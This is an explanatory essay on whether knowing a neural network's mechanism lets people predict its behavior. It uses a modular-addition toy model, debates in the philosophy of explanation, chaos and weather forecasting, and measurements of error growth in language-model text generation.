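# Does understanding a neural network's mechanism let us predict its behavior?

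## What would it mean to predict a network from its mechanism?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable settings, which a computer tunes on examples until the function does some task well. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out how a tuned network produces its answers by studying its internal parts as well as the answers. One of the field's stated aims is to use this understanding to predict what a network will do in situations nobody has tried yet. Whether that aim is reasonable depends a good deal on what counts as knowing how a network works and on what one wants to predict.

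### Networks and their parts

A network's adjustable settings are numbers called weights, which normally stay fixed after training. Large language models, the networks that generate text, have billions of them. Activations are the temporary numbers that the network computes from a particular input, layer by layer, by multiplying, adding and applying simple nonlinear functions. A forward pass is one run of this computation from input to output.

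A language model takes in text as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. Most language models are transformers, a design in which components called attention heads carry information between positions in the text. For example, a head at the end of a sentence can pull in a name from ten words back. Each run of the model, called a forward pass, ends with a probability for every token that might come next. A separate sampling procedure picks one token and appends it to the text. A thousand-token answer takes a thousand passes, and each token picked becomes part of the input to later passes.

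A network's weights are set by training, not written by hand. They start as random values. In a procedure called gradient descent, the computer measures the network's error on a batch of examples, calculates which way to change each weight to reduce that error, changes them all slightly, and repeats this many times. Developers therefore "specify how models learn, but not what they learn", as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) put it in *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

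Interpretability researchers try to recover the part of a network that nobody specified. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that these researchers look for different kinds of things. Some study single neurons, the smallest computing units. Others look for features, which are patterns of activation that track something in the input, or for circuits, which are groups of parts that carry out a computation together. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in a review of the field called *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe the work as breaking the network into components, guessing what each one does and then testing the guesses.

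In one of their examples, a small transformer learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. On a clock with 113 hours, 57 plus 88 is 145, which is one full turn plus 32, so the answer is 32. A person would add the numbers and subtract 113, but the network had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which researchers understood only in retrospect.

Stripped of its irregularities, the method fits in a paragraph. Picture a set of clock hands turning at different speeds, where hand *k* makes *k* full turns as a number runs from 0 to 113. The network converts each of the two inputs, *a* and *b*, into hand positions, and adding the numbers amounts to adding the angles. It then gives every candidate answer *c* a score:

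score(*c*) = sum over the hands *k* of cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113)

Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the right answer. A wrong answer can bring one cosine close to 1, but it will usually make another much lower, so the sum is largest for the right answer.

### What a shorter description adds

A network like this has hundreds of thousands of weights, and the description above replaces them with one formula and a list of hands. Such a description gives mechanistic understanding, which is knowledge of how a network's internal parts produce its outputs, in a form shorter or more usable than the full list of weights. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that interpretability researchers do not yet share a formal definition of a "mechanistic description". But any definition needs some condition on length or usability, because without one, anyone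 with a copy of the weights would already understand the network completely.

Anyone who wants to know what a network does with a given input can run it, which raises the question of what a theory would add. This puzzle sets the study of neural networks apart from most other sciences. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts networks with brains, noting that researchers can measure, replicate and manipulate a network's operations and its whole training history. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) compare the situation to that of a physicist who can see and move every particle in the universe. Even exact observations and perfectly repeatable experiments do not by themselves provide understanding.

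There is hardly any reason to predict the clock network's behavior from its mechanism. It has only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions, and a laptop can run them all in moments, producing a table of every answer the network will ever give. A language model has far too many possible inputs for this. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 different prompts of only ten tokens, and real prompts run to thousands. Kästner and Crook's central argument in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* is that nobody can test such a system exhaustively, so testing alone cannot rule out harmful, unexpected behavior on an input that nobody tried. They claim that knowing how the parts work together would let people anticipate the untested cases.

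The clock network shows how that could work. Suppose its trainers show it a third of the 12,769 questions and hold back the rest. A network that had only memorized its examples would answer those questions as well as one that had learned the rotating hands, so testing on them cannot distinguish the two. Only the network that had learned the rotating hands would reliably answer the held-back questions. Researchers can find out which network they have by examining its internals, before anyone asks it a new question. The shorter description is useful because it covers cases that were not in the evidence for it.

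Ayonrinde and Jaburi tie understanding to compression for much the same reason. A good explanation exploits regularities, so a few statements can reproduce many observations or predict further ones. They caution that a person must also be able to reason with the explanation, since a zip file compresses data without helping anyone understand it.

### Explanation and prediction

Sharkey and colleagues define the field's goal partly in terms of prediction. They count someone as understanding a network's decision-making if that person can use knowledge of its mechanisms to "successfully predict its behavior (even on arbitrary inputs)" or to achieve other practical goals, such as controlling it more precisely. An engineer who could use a mechanism to steer a network, but could not predict what it would do when left alone, would therefore still meet this definition.

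Others put causal explanation first. Ayonrinde and Jaburi write that interpretability researchers, unlike most people in machine learning, "are in the explanation business." They require an explanation to follow the network's actual computation step by step, not just match its outputs. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) also define the goal as causal explanation. They consider support for intervention its key virtue, since a person who knows which parts produce a behavior knows where to change it. They doubt that a network has one true decomposition into parts. In their view, researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, and the best choice may depend on which of these they want.

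The camps are closer than they may seem, because both expect explanations to yield predictions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, too, require explanations to be falsifiable, and their companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), takes this to mean that they yield testable predictions. The camps still disagree about whether successful prediction is part of understanding or only evidence of it.

Philosophers of science debated a very similar question in the middle of the twentieth century. In *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, Hempel and Oppenheim (1948) held that we explain an event by deducing it from general laws and the conditions that preceded it. Their opening example is a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The column drops briefly before it rises, because the glass warms and expands first, and then the mercury expands more. On this view, explanation and prediction have the same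 logical form and differ only in whether someone makes the argument after the event or before it. Hempel and Oppenheim therefore held that an explanation is not fully adequate unless it could have been used to predict the event, given the same facts in time.

The thesis has counterexamples in both directions. Wesley Salmon, who counts himself among the many who rejected it, gives the standard ones in *Four Decades of Scientific Explanation* (1989). A sharp fall in a barometer lets a sailor predict a storm but does not explain it, because falling air pressure causes both the barometer's fall and the storm. Conversely, untreated syphilis explains why a patient has paresis, a late form of the disease that only people with untreated syphilis develop. But only about 25% of untreated patients get paresis, so the best prediction for any one of them is that they will not.

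In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), Hempel defended the claim that every adequate explanation is a potential prediction, but conceded that the converse was open to question. Salmon allowed that the paresis example does not affect the strictly deductive version of Hempel's claim, where the event follows from the premises and so could always have been deduced earlier. The example does count against the version that includes statistical explanations. Many critics concluded from the barometer example that an explanation has to cite causes, a view that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* describes at length.

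Researchers often train a small classifier, called a probe, to read some fact off a network's activations. Hu and colleagues warn that a probe can succeed even when the network doesn't use that fact to produce its output. Such a probe might predict the network's behavior quite well without revealing anything about its mechanism.

A forward pass is deterministic arithmetic, so the complete list of weights plus the input entails the output, and Hempel's thesis holds trivially. But deducing the output this way is just doing the forward pass on paper. A description short enough to count as understanding leaves things out, and those omissions make the answer uncertain. This is where the paresis problem can arise. A researcher may correctly trace a mistake to a particular attention head, even though the same head does the same thing in many cases where the network answers correctly. Only experiments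 can show how much a short description can omit and still predict the output.

### Five things to forecast

Behavior comes in several forms, and knowing a network's mechanism may let us predict one form but not another. Sharkey and colleagues separate two predictive uses of interpretability, one for behavior in novel situations and one for abilities that appear during training, but sorting the evidence requires finer distinctions. The clock network can illustrate five of these forms.

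The most direct prediction is the effect of an intervention, such as ablation, which means removing or neutralizing part of a network. Suppose someone erases every hand except the one that makes eight turns. Anyone could guess that accuracy will fall, but the formula also implies which errors will be most common. Since 8 × 14 = 112, one short of 113, an answer that is 14 hours off now scores about 0.998, against 1 for the right one. Even slight irregularities in the weights will therefore cause errors, and most of them should be 14 hours off in either direction. Hu and colleagues similarly distinguish a part's causal relevance, which means that it matters, from its causal role, which means what it does. They ask researchers to state the operation they think a part performs and to derive where an effect should appear and what should stay unchanged. This is harder in real networks than in the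 toy, because later components can partly compensate for an ablation, by an amount that varies from input to input.

The next kind of prediction is the network's answer to one new input. Suppose the network is asked for 57 + 88 modulo 113, a question held out of its training. Someone who has found the rotating hands by studying other questions can predict the answer, 32. People already understand this task, so the network can only do it well or badly. A harder version is predicting how a language model will respond to an out-of-distribution input, which is a kind of input that was absent from the data researchers used to train or study the model.

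A forecaster may also want to know how often something happens over many inputs, such as how many of the 12,769 answers are wrong, without needing to know which. The mechanism affects this through the gap between the best score and the runner-up. The gap is about 0.0015 with only the eight-turn hand, and adding a hand that makes a single turn widens it to roughly 0.1. Given the typical size of the irregularities in the scores, one can estimate how often they will exceed the gap, and so how often the network will err, without working through any particular sum.

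We might also want to predict the course of a long generated text. The clock network gives one answer and stops, but we can put it in a loop that feeds its two latest numbers back in as the next question. Starting from 1 and 1, it produces 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on, the Fibonacci numbers wrapped around the dial. If the network never errs, we can predict the whole sequence using number theory, which shows that it returns to its starting point after exactly 76 steps. But if one answer is wrong by a single hour, the error passes into the following sums and grows as the Fibonacci numbers do. Nine answers later it is 55 hours, when two numbers on this dial can be at most 56 hours apart. Physicists measure this kind of growth with Lyapunov exponents. Even a network that erred at random on only one question in a hundred would have about a 47% chance of getting 76 answers in a row right.

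This target is also the furthest from what most researchers have studied. Sharkey and colleagues observe that the field has concentrated on predictions at a single time step. Ayonrinde and Jaburi exclude the sampling procedure from mechanistic interpretability altogether, because they consider it a property of the wider system rather than the model. Hempel warned that even a forecast of the planets' positions needs the premise that nothing will interfere, such as a comet striking Mars. That premise holds for a forward pass but not for a conversation, where another person also affects what happens.

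The last kind of prediction is about the course of training. Researchers first noticed grokking in small networks doing arithmetic. A network that groks seems for a long time only to memorize its examples, then abruptly begins to answer new ones correctly. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, this was discovered because a researcher forgot to stop a training run before going on vacation. Somebody watching the clock network half-way through training might want to forecast when the change will come, or which hands the finished network will use, but the formula doesn't help with either because it describes only the finished network. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* finds that the field as a whole has worked more on what trained networks have learned than on how and why those mechanisms form.

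### When a mechanism licenses a forecast

Knowing a network's mechanism lets us predict its behavior if it gives us good reason to rely on a forecast before we see the result. Besides having a plausible account of the network's internals, someone must at least state the forecast beforehand. An example from Kästner and Crook shows why. CLIP, a network that matches images with text, would classify an apple as a phone if someone stuck a paper label reading "phone" on it. Researchers found neurons in CLIP that respond both to images of things and to written words, and Kästner and Crook write that this knowledge made the behavior easy to explain and predict. That is probably true, but they don't say whether anyone wrote the prediction down before the first apple was labeled, and many mechanisms would have seemed to fit the result afterward.

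The forecast must also hold outside the cases that researchers used to find the mechanism. If they worked out the clock network's rotating hands from a few hundred sums, correct forecasts for those same sums don't count, and they have to test the forecast on sums they held back. Even that test is easy, because every held-back sum still uses two numbers between 0 and 112, so the network has no truly unfamiliar inputs on which the description could fail.

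Finally, the forecast has to beat a stated baseline. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends comparing any finding with what the same method turns up under a null hypothesis, where there is nothing to find. Twenty such comparisons are enough to reach the conventional 5% threshold, since the smallest attainable p-value is then 1/21. Forecasts have two further baselines. The first is running the network. This gives the exact output for a single input, so a mechanism can improve on it only by taking less computation, giving the answer earlier, or covering cases that nobody can run. The second is what a sensible person would guess without looking inside. For the clock network, guessing that it adds correctly predicts 32 just as well as the formula does. The mechanism gives a better forecast only where the network makes errors, or where there was real doubt that it had learned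 to add at all.

| Target | What running the network offers | A guess made without looking inside |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of an intervention | The exact result, if one makes the edit and runs it | Damage lowers accuracy |
| Answer to one new input | The exact output, for one forward pass | The network does its task correctly |
| Frequencies over many inputs | An estimate from a sample, weak for rare events | The rate in past tests |
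| Course of a long text | One possible text per run | What similar texts usually look like |
| Course of training | The answer, once the run is finished and paid for | The curves of earlier runs, extended |

Current interpretability methods do not by themselves justify such predictions. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) grades four common families of methods on falsifiability, reproducibility and predictability, and none meets all three standards. Sparse autoencoders, which split activations into features, and probes each get a "maybe" on predictability, the highest grade given. The other two families, attention patterns and networks built around human-chosen concepts, fail that standard.

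## What does weather forecasting show about predicting a system whose laws are known?

The atmosphere obeys laws of motion and heat that physicists worked out in the nineteenth century. Weather services have used computers to solve approximate versions of those laws since the 1950s, yet forecasts of a particular day's weather are still nearly useless more than about two weeks ahead. Meteorologists have spent sixty years working out why, and learning which kinds of forecast remain useful further ahead. Much of what they found applies to any system that repeatedly takes its own output as input, as a language model does when it writes.

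### A simple system that defeats long forecasts

Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, studied a drastically simplified model of a fluid layer heated from below. Warm fluid rises, cold fluid sinks, and three numbers describe the state of the whole layer. X is the strength of the circulation, Y is the temperature difference between the rising and sinking currents, and Z measures how far the temperature profile departs from a straight line. Three equations fix how fast each number changes:

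dX/dt = −10X + 10Y

dY/dt = −XZ + 28X − Y

dZ/dt = XY − (8/3)Z

The constant 28 sets the strength of the heating. The equations contain no randomness, so the same starting values always produce the same trajectory, the sequence of states the system passes through.

Lorenz solved the equations on a desk-sized computer that took about a second for each step of 0.01 time units. The fluid began almost at rest and soon came close to a steady circulation, then oscillated around it more and more widely. After about 1,650 steps, it began to reverse direction at irregular intervals and never settled into a repeating pattern.

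Lorenz showed that a bounded trajectory that doesn't repeat itself must be unstable. A system that stays within bounds must eventually come very close to a state it has already been in. If close states stayed close, the system would keep repeating its past almost exactly. Since it doesn't, close states must eventually separate. Lorenz had found what mathematicians now call chaos, though Science News' *Born half a century ago, chaos theory languished for years* notes that his paper doesn't use the word.

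Lorenz plotted each peak of Z against the next one to see how fast states separate. The points fell almost exactly on a single tent-shaped curve. In an idealized version, with the peaks rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, a peak M below one half is followed by a peak of 2M, and a peak M above one half is followed by a peak of 2 − 2M. A small error in M doubles with each peak, so an error of 0.001 grows to about half the full range in nine peaks.

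Lorenz pointed out that someone who had never seen the three equations could draw this curve from the data and use it to forecast. Those forecasts would have two sources of error, the curve and the measured starting value, and knowing the equations would remove only the first. Lorenz concluded that forecasts far enough ahead must fail by any method "unless the present conditions are known exactly." He left open how far ahead that would be for the real atmosphere, which could conceivably be a few days or a few centuries.

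### The horizon formula

Suppose a forecaster measures the starting state with a small error δ. If nearby trajectories separate at an average exponential rate λ, the error after a time *t* is about δe^(λt). The rate λ is the largest Lyapunov exponent. Its exact definition first lets the starting error shrink toward zero and then lets the time run to infinity:

λ = lim (t → ∞) lim (δ → 0) (1/t) ln(error after time t / δ)

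A system with three variables has three such exponents, because an error can grow in some directions while it shrinks in others. The largest one matters most, since almost any error lies partly in the fastest-growing direction. According to *Predictability and Chaos* (Smith, 2003), a deterministic system that stays within bounds is chaotic if its largest exponent is positive.

The predictability horizon follows directly. A forecaster who can tolerate an error of Δ has until the time T at which δe^(λT) = Δ. Dividing by δ and taking logarithms gives

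T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

For Lorenz's equations, the error growth rate λ is about 0.906 per time unit. Suppose a forecast stops being useful when its error reaches Δ = 10, a bit less than half the distance between the two steady circulations that the trajectory loops around. With a starting error of 0.001, the horizon is ln(10,000)/0.906, or about 10 time units. One loop takes about 0.7 units, so the forecast lasts roughly fourteen loops. Instruments a thousand times as precise would lengthen the horizon by ln(1,000)/0.906, or only about 7.6 units. Another thousandfold improvement would add the same amount, because the horizon grows with the logarithm of the precision.

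The formula gives an average, but a forecaster starts from one particular state. Researchers therefore also calculate finite-time exponents, which apply the same ratio over a limited stretch of trajectory, and local exponents, which describe growth around a single state. Both can differ greatly from λ. Smith compares a system where errors double at every step with one where they halve on nine steps out of ten and grow by a factor of 2^19, about half a million, on the tenth. The two systems have the same Lyapunov exponent, but in the second, errors shrink on most steps.

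Error growth in Lorenz's system is uneven too. An error doubles in less than one time unit from some starting states but takes several from others, and in one region every small error shrinks. Smith also warns that anyone can compute a finite-time exponent for any system, chaotic or not, so a positive value over a short stretch is no evidence of exponential growth. The same warning applies to exponents measured in language models, because their texts are finite.

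Smith concludes that chaos by itself limits forecasts much less than people tend to think. The Lyapunov exponent describes how infinitesimal errors grow over infinite time, but real forecasts have finite errors and cover finite periods.

### A limit that better measurement may not remove

According to the horizon formula, Lorenz's three-variable system can be predicted any distance ahead, given enough finite precision. In 1969 Lorenz argued that this may not be true of the atmosphere, because it contains motions of every size, from continental storm systems down to gusts, and errors grow faster in the smaller ones.

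*Climatic Predictability* (Lorenz, 1975) describes how a forecast would go wrong even if the large-scale weather were measured perfectly. Errors in the smallest motions reach their full size within a fraction of a day. These errors are still small, but small motions disturb larger ones, and after about a day the large-scale forecast is off by about one degree in temperature and one meter per second in wind. Those errors then double about every three days, just as they would if they had been present from the start.

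Lecture slides from ECMWF (2017), the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, give a short argument for why the limit is finite even though there are always smaller motions to measure. Let *k* be the wavenumber, which is large for small eddies, and suppose the flow's energy falls off as k^(−p). Dimensional analysis then suggests that an error takes a time proportional to k^((p−3)/2) to spread from eddies of one size to eddies twice as large. For turbulence with p = 5/3, each halving of the eddy size multiplies this time by 2^(−2/3), or about 0.63.

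Suppose the last transfer, into the largest weather systems, takes five days. The total for an error that starts at an arbitrarily small scale is

5 × (1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + …) = 5/(1 − 0.63) ≈ 13.5 days

Each time we halve the size of the smallest eddies we measure, we add a smaller term to this sum. The tenth halving adds less than two hours and the twentieth about a minute. If p were 3 or more, the terms would not shrink and the horizon could grow without limit.

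The atmosphere's energy follows the 5/3 slope only in motions smaller than about 400 kilometers; at larger scales the slope is near 3. This complicates the estimate but doesn't remove the limit, because the infinitely many terms are all at small scales. *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* reports that critics mainly objected to Lorenz's use of equations for two-dimensional flow while emphasizing results for the 5/3 slope. Durran and Gingrich (2014) found that in ensemble simulations of two winter storms, the starting errors were largest at the longest wavelengths. They suggest that large-scale errors, rather than a cascade from the smallest eddies, may often limit such forecasts. The smallest eddies could still set a limit, but it would show up only after the larger errors were gone.

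### Do machine-learned weather models have the same limit?

Since about 2022, neural networks have rivaled the best physics-based weather models. Most learn from about forty years of reconstructed past weather to predict the state of the atmosphere 6 to 24 hours ahead from its current state, and they make longer forecasts by repeating this step. They are a useful test case because they forecast well even though nobody specified their inner workings.

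Selz and Craig tested six AI weather models in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026). They use "butterfly effect" to mean the finite limit on prediction described in 1969, not chaos in general. They started each model five times from states that differed by a thousandth of today's usual measurement uncertainty. In ICON, a physics-based model run on a very fine grid, the variance in wind between the runs grew about 100,000-fold in twelve hours, mostly where it was raining. None of the six AI models reproduced this growth in a physically consistent way. Some showed no fast growth. In the others, rounding noise from the graphics processors caused the fast growth, which disappeared in two models when Selz and Craig ran them on an ordinary processor.

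They then varied the starting uncertainty over a factor of a thousand. As it shrank, ICON's horizon leveled off at 12 to 13 days, as the 1969 argument predicts. The noise-free networks' horizon kept lengthening by the same amount each time the uncertainty was cut by the same factor, in line with the logarithmic formula. From the second day on, however, errors in all the models grew at about the same rate, doubling roughly once a day. Real forecasts operate in this regime, which helps explain how the networks can forecast well while getting the ultimate limit wrong.

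In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) trace the missing effect to coarse-graining, which means describing a system by a few summary quantities that leave out finer detail. Weather archives record coarse averages at intervals of an hour or more. To test the idea, the researchers trained twelve networks of identical design on data of varying completeness from another of Lorenz's toy systems, which has 8 slow variables coupled to 256 fast ones. A network trained on the complete data reproduced the fast error growth. One trained only on the slow variables, at coarse intervals, had a Lyapunov exponent about one-eighth of the correct value, but its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times as accurate.

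So the less complete model was the better forecaster. Hassanzadeh and colleagues explain that it had learned the average effect of the fast variables without tracking them, so errors in those variables didn't carry over into its forecasts. They found the same trade-off in Pangu-Weather, a network with versions that use different time steps. Going from 24-hour to 1-hour steps made its error growth more like ICON's, but shortened its useful forecasts from 9.3 days to 2.0. This result is weaker evidence than the toy system, because the 1-hour version needs 24 times as many steps per day and each step adds an error of its own.

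Vonich and Hakim (2025) pose a more radical challenge in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*. They used gradient descent to adjust the starting states of GraphCast, another weather network, to bring its output closer to the weather that followed. Over 732 starting times in 2020, this cut the error at ten days by an average of 86%. In a smaller set of longer runs, the forecasts stayed useful by a common standard for 27.5 days. The adjustments were about as large as ordinary measurement error. Vonich and Hakim infer that small-scale errors may affect the large scales only weakly, so the atmosphere may be predictable for a month or more.

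These are hindcasts, since finding the right starting state required knowing the outcome. Some of the gain came from compensating for GraphCast's own faults. When Vonich and Hakim put the adjusted states into Pangu-Weather, the error in its four-day forecasts fell by 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast. However, Pangu-Weather could use only part of the adjusted information.

In a chaotic model, a tiny change at the start can have the same effect as a later disturbance. If errors double at every step, a random disturbance of size *e* at step *n* has the same effect from then on as changing the starting value by e/2^n. Gradient descent could therefore find a starting state that compensates for a month of disturbances from unseen small-scale weather. A good fit found afterward doesn't prove that the disturbances were weak, or that anyone could have found that starting state in advance.

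### Forecasting with probabilities

A single forecast can fail because nobody knows the exact starting state, so a natural response is to forecast from all the plausible ones. In 1969, Edward Epstein proposed predicting the probability distribution of states directly. His method, as Farago (1978) describes it, replaces the equations for the variables with equations for their moments, which are the averages of the variables and of their products. Lorenz's three variables need nine such equations, three for averages and six for products of two variables, including squares. A weather model with ten million variables would need about fifty trillion.

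In 1974 Cecil Leith proposed a method that takes less computation, running the ordinary model several times from randomly chosen starting states. American and European weather services began making these forecasts, called ensemble forecasts, in December 1992.

The European service starts with the best available estimate of the current atmosphere and creates 50 altered versions of it, with changes about as large as the uncertainty in the observations. It then runs the model forward from each version, also varying the parts of the model that approximate processes too small to simulate. If 15 of the 50 runs bring rain to Vienna on Friday, the estimated chance of rain is 30%. Users can also judge how far to trust the forecast by how much the runs disagree. Lorenz (2005), in *A look at some details of the growth of initial uncertainties*, measures uncertainty by this disagreement, calculated as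 the root-mean-square distance of the runs from their average.

Smith shows 512 runs of Lorenz's 1963 equations, all started from states that the observations cannot tell apart. The runs first spread out, then draw closer for a while as they cross the region where errors shrink, and later split between the two directions of circulation. At 2.7 time units, their average is near X = 0, but none of the runs is there. Publishing only that average as the forecast would minimize the expected squared error, but it would predict a state that could not occur.

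You can't judge a probability forecast by a single outcome, because a dry Friday doesn't refute a 30% chance of rain. Forecasters instead check a long series of forecasts for calibration and skill. If the forecasts are calibrated, it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance. If they have skill, they improve on a simple baseline, such as always forecasting the local average. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who announces 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but has no skill over that baseline.

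The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for none), so lower is better. The constant 30% forecast scores 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Suppose another forecaster says 90% on a quarter of the days and 10% on the rest, and it rains on 90% and 10% of those days respectively. That forecaster scores 0.09, a 57% improvement over the baseline. For quantities such as temperature, forecasters use a related measure, the continuous ranked probability score, which compares the whole forecast distribution with what happened.

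Neural networks can now produce ensembles too, some without altering the starting state. Google DeepMind's GenCast is a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into a realistic sample. It uses the two most recent states of the atmosphere to generate a possible state 12 hours later, then repeats this step to build a forecast. Running the forecast again with new noise produces another member of the ensemble. Other networks learn to produce a suitable spread of forecasts by training for a good continuous ranked probability score.

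*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) compared four such models with the European ensemble over five days from a single date. At large scales the spread grew realistically in all four. But the models reproduced the fast early growth of small errors poorly, and three of them did not move energy from small motions to large ones as the physics-based model does. Although it covers only one date, the comparison shows that an ensemble can have about the right spread without producing it the way the atmosphere does. Good probabilities are therefore weak evidence that a model has the right mechanism.

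### Why climate is easier than weather

We can safely predict years ahead that January in Chicago will be colder than July, even though no one can forecast a particular January day that far ahead. The seasonal prediction is about statistics over many states of the atmosphere, which depend much less on the atmosphere's initial state than the weather on a single day does.

Lorenz's three equations stay valid if X and Y both change sign, so the two directions of circulation are equivalent, and over a long run the fluid spends half its time in each. This holds for practically every starting state, including those from which the motion can be predicted only ten time units ahead. We can also use the equations to predict the effect of changing the heating. If the heating parameter is lowered from 28 to below 1, the circulation dies out from any starting state.

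Lorenz calls this last sort climatic prediction "of the second kind." It describes how the statistics would respond to a change in conditions, such as a doubling of carbon dioxide, but not the order in which states occur. Prediction of the first kind follows the climate through time, for example to forecast whether next winter will be colder than normal. Slowly changing parts of the system can make this possible. If the sea surface is unusually warm and changes slowly, a different set of weather states will be likely over the coming months.

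Knowing the mechanism is especially valuable for predictions of the second kind. Weather records contain no example of doubled carbon dioxide, so we can learn little about its effects by extending past averages. A model that represents the relevant physics can at least be run under the new conditions.

However, a system's statistics sometimes depend on its starting state. With a heating value of 10, Lorenz's equations settle into one of two steady circulations, and the starting state determines which. Lorenz calls such systems intransitive. Others are "almost intransitive," which means they stay in one regime for so long that it looks permanent, then switch to another. Lorenz mentions a conjecture that ice ages and the warm periods between them are such regimes. Even a long record of an almost intransitive system can give badly wrong estimates of its future averages.

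### When the model itself is wrong

The forecast errors discussed so far come mostly from uncertainty about the starting state. Judd and Smith (2001) separate this uncertainty from model error by studying the ideal case of a perfect model. Noisy observations still leave a set of states that can't be told apart, but an ensemble drawn from that set gives reliable probabilities. This reliability is no longer guaranteed when the model is imperfect.

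The French mathematician Laplace imagined an intelligence that knows every law and the exact present state, and so can calculate the whole future. *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* (Frigg, Bradley, Du and Smith, 2014) gives this demon two apprentices. The senior apprentice knows the laws but has only an approximate starting state, so he forecasts with an ensemble of possible starting states. The freshman has the same limitation, and his laws are also slightly wrong. His ensembles may then assign high probability to things that will not happen, and nothing in them shows the error.

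For example, suppose the true tent-shaped rule for Lorenz's peaks multiplies by 2, as before, and the forecaster's version multiplies by 1.99, an error of half a percent. Both start from exactly 0.137.

| Step | True value | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.137 | 0.137 |
| 2 | 0.548 | 0.543 |
| 4 | 0.192 | 0.178 |
| 6 | 0.768 | 0.706 |
| 8 | 0.928 | 0.827 |
| 10 | 0.288 | 0.683 |

If the forecaster is unsure of the starting value and runs an ensemble covering everything within 0.0001 of it, the members lie between about 0.59 and 0.78 after ten steps. The true value is 0.288, far outside that range. Adding members would only fill in the same range, and a more exact starting value would narrow it around the wrong answer.

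Yet the faulty rule gets the long-run statistics nearly right, since under both rules the values lie above one half about half the time. The replies to Frigg and colleagues depend partly on this sort of difference. Winsberg and Goodwin (2016) objected that a general argument from simple examples cannot settle whether climate models are useful, because that depends on the model and the question people use it to answer. Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg (2019) argued that small errors in a model's equations have no mathematical equivalent of the butterfly effect, so we have no reason to assume that they usually ruin forecasts. The objections seem right within their scope, since the example proves that a small structural error can ruin an ensemble forecast but doesn't show how often that happens.

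Structural errors also become harder to see when conditions change. Lorenz describes simple climate models that use the Earth's average temperature to calculate how much sunlight it reflects. Researchers fitted that relation to measurements taken only during a warm period between ice ages. The relation may match those measurements well and still fail in an ice age, which is when someone would want to use it.

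Weather forecasters try to guard against errors in their models by varying the models as well as the starting states. They also check their forecast probabilities against each day's weather. This check relies on new outcomes, so it is much weaker for rare events and for conditions that have not occurred yet.

Errors in the laws matter most to someone trying to forecast a neural network from its mechanism. The prompt gives the starting state exactly and the weights give the laws exactly, so a researcher who has both is in the position of Laplace's demon, apart from rounding. But a forecast from understanding replaces the weights with a shorter description, and whatever that description omits is an error in the laws. Measuring the activations more precisely or applying the same description to many similar prompts will not reduce this error. The looped clock network from the previous section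 makes its first mistake because of an irregularity that the formula omits, so a forecaster using the formula cannot predict that mistake, even knowing both starting numbers exactly.

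## How far ahead can a language model's text be forecast?

A small difference between two runs of a language model can grow as the text gets longer. Differences can also grow within a single forward pass, as activations move from one layer to the next. Researchers have described both as chaos, but only growth across tokens limits how far ahead anyone can forecast a text. A forward pass ends after a fixed number of layers, each with its own weights, while generation applies the same network over and over, like a weather model taking one time step after another.

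### Growth across layers

In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) measured both kinds of growth in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small open model with 28 layers that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They removed chance from the choice of tokens by using greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. The model represents each token of the prompt by an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers. Before each run, they added a tiny random vector to these embeddings, then tracked how far the runs drifted apart.

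To see which parts of the network enlarge a difference, they calculated each part's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives that gives the change in each output number for a slight change in any input number. If the largest factor by which this matrix can stretch a vector is above 1, the part can enlarge a small difference.

Feed-forward blocks, which process each token's position separately, can enlarge differences in every layer, and so can attention. The most that attention can enlarge a difference grows roughly with the square root of the text's length. Normalization steps counteract this by rescaling the activations to a standard size, which shrinks a difference whenever the activations have grown, and by removing the part of the difference that only makes the activations larger or smaller overall. Residual connections add a block's input to its output, so they carry a difference forward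 to the next block. Jaca and colleagues show in their analysis that this helps a difference persist, although their abstract groups residual connections with the stabilizing parts.

With all the parts working together, a difference grew quickly in the first few layers, leveled off in the middle of the network and shrank in the last layers. In the middle layers, its size was almost exactly proportional to the original disturbance, except when the disturbance was so small that rounding errors dominated. A single forward pass therefore keeps differences fairly contained, even though most of its parts can enlarge them.

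Earlier claims of chaos relied on growth across layers. Li, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Activation and Chaotic Dynamics in Large Language Models*, defined a "quasi-Lyapunov exponent", the average logarithmic growth per layer of a difference in activations. They slightly changed single activations in a 40-layer model and found that the differences mostly shrank in shallow layers and grew in deep ones. They illustrated this with one input, "Cats are animals". The model has only 40 layers, and each follows a different rule, so growth across them cannot establish sustained exponential growth.

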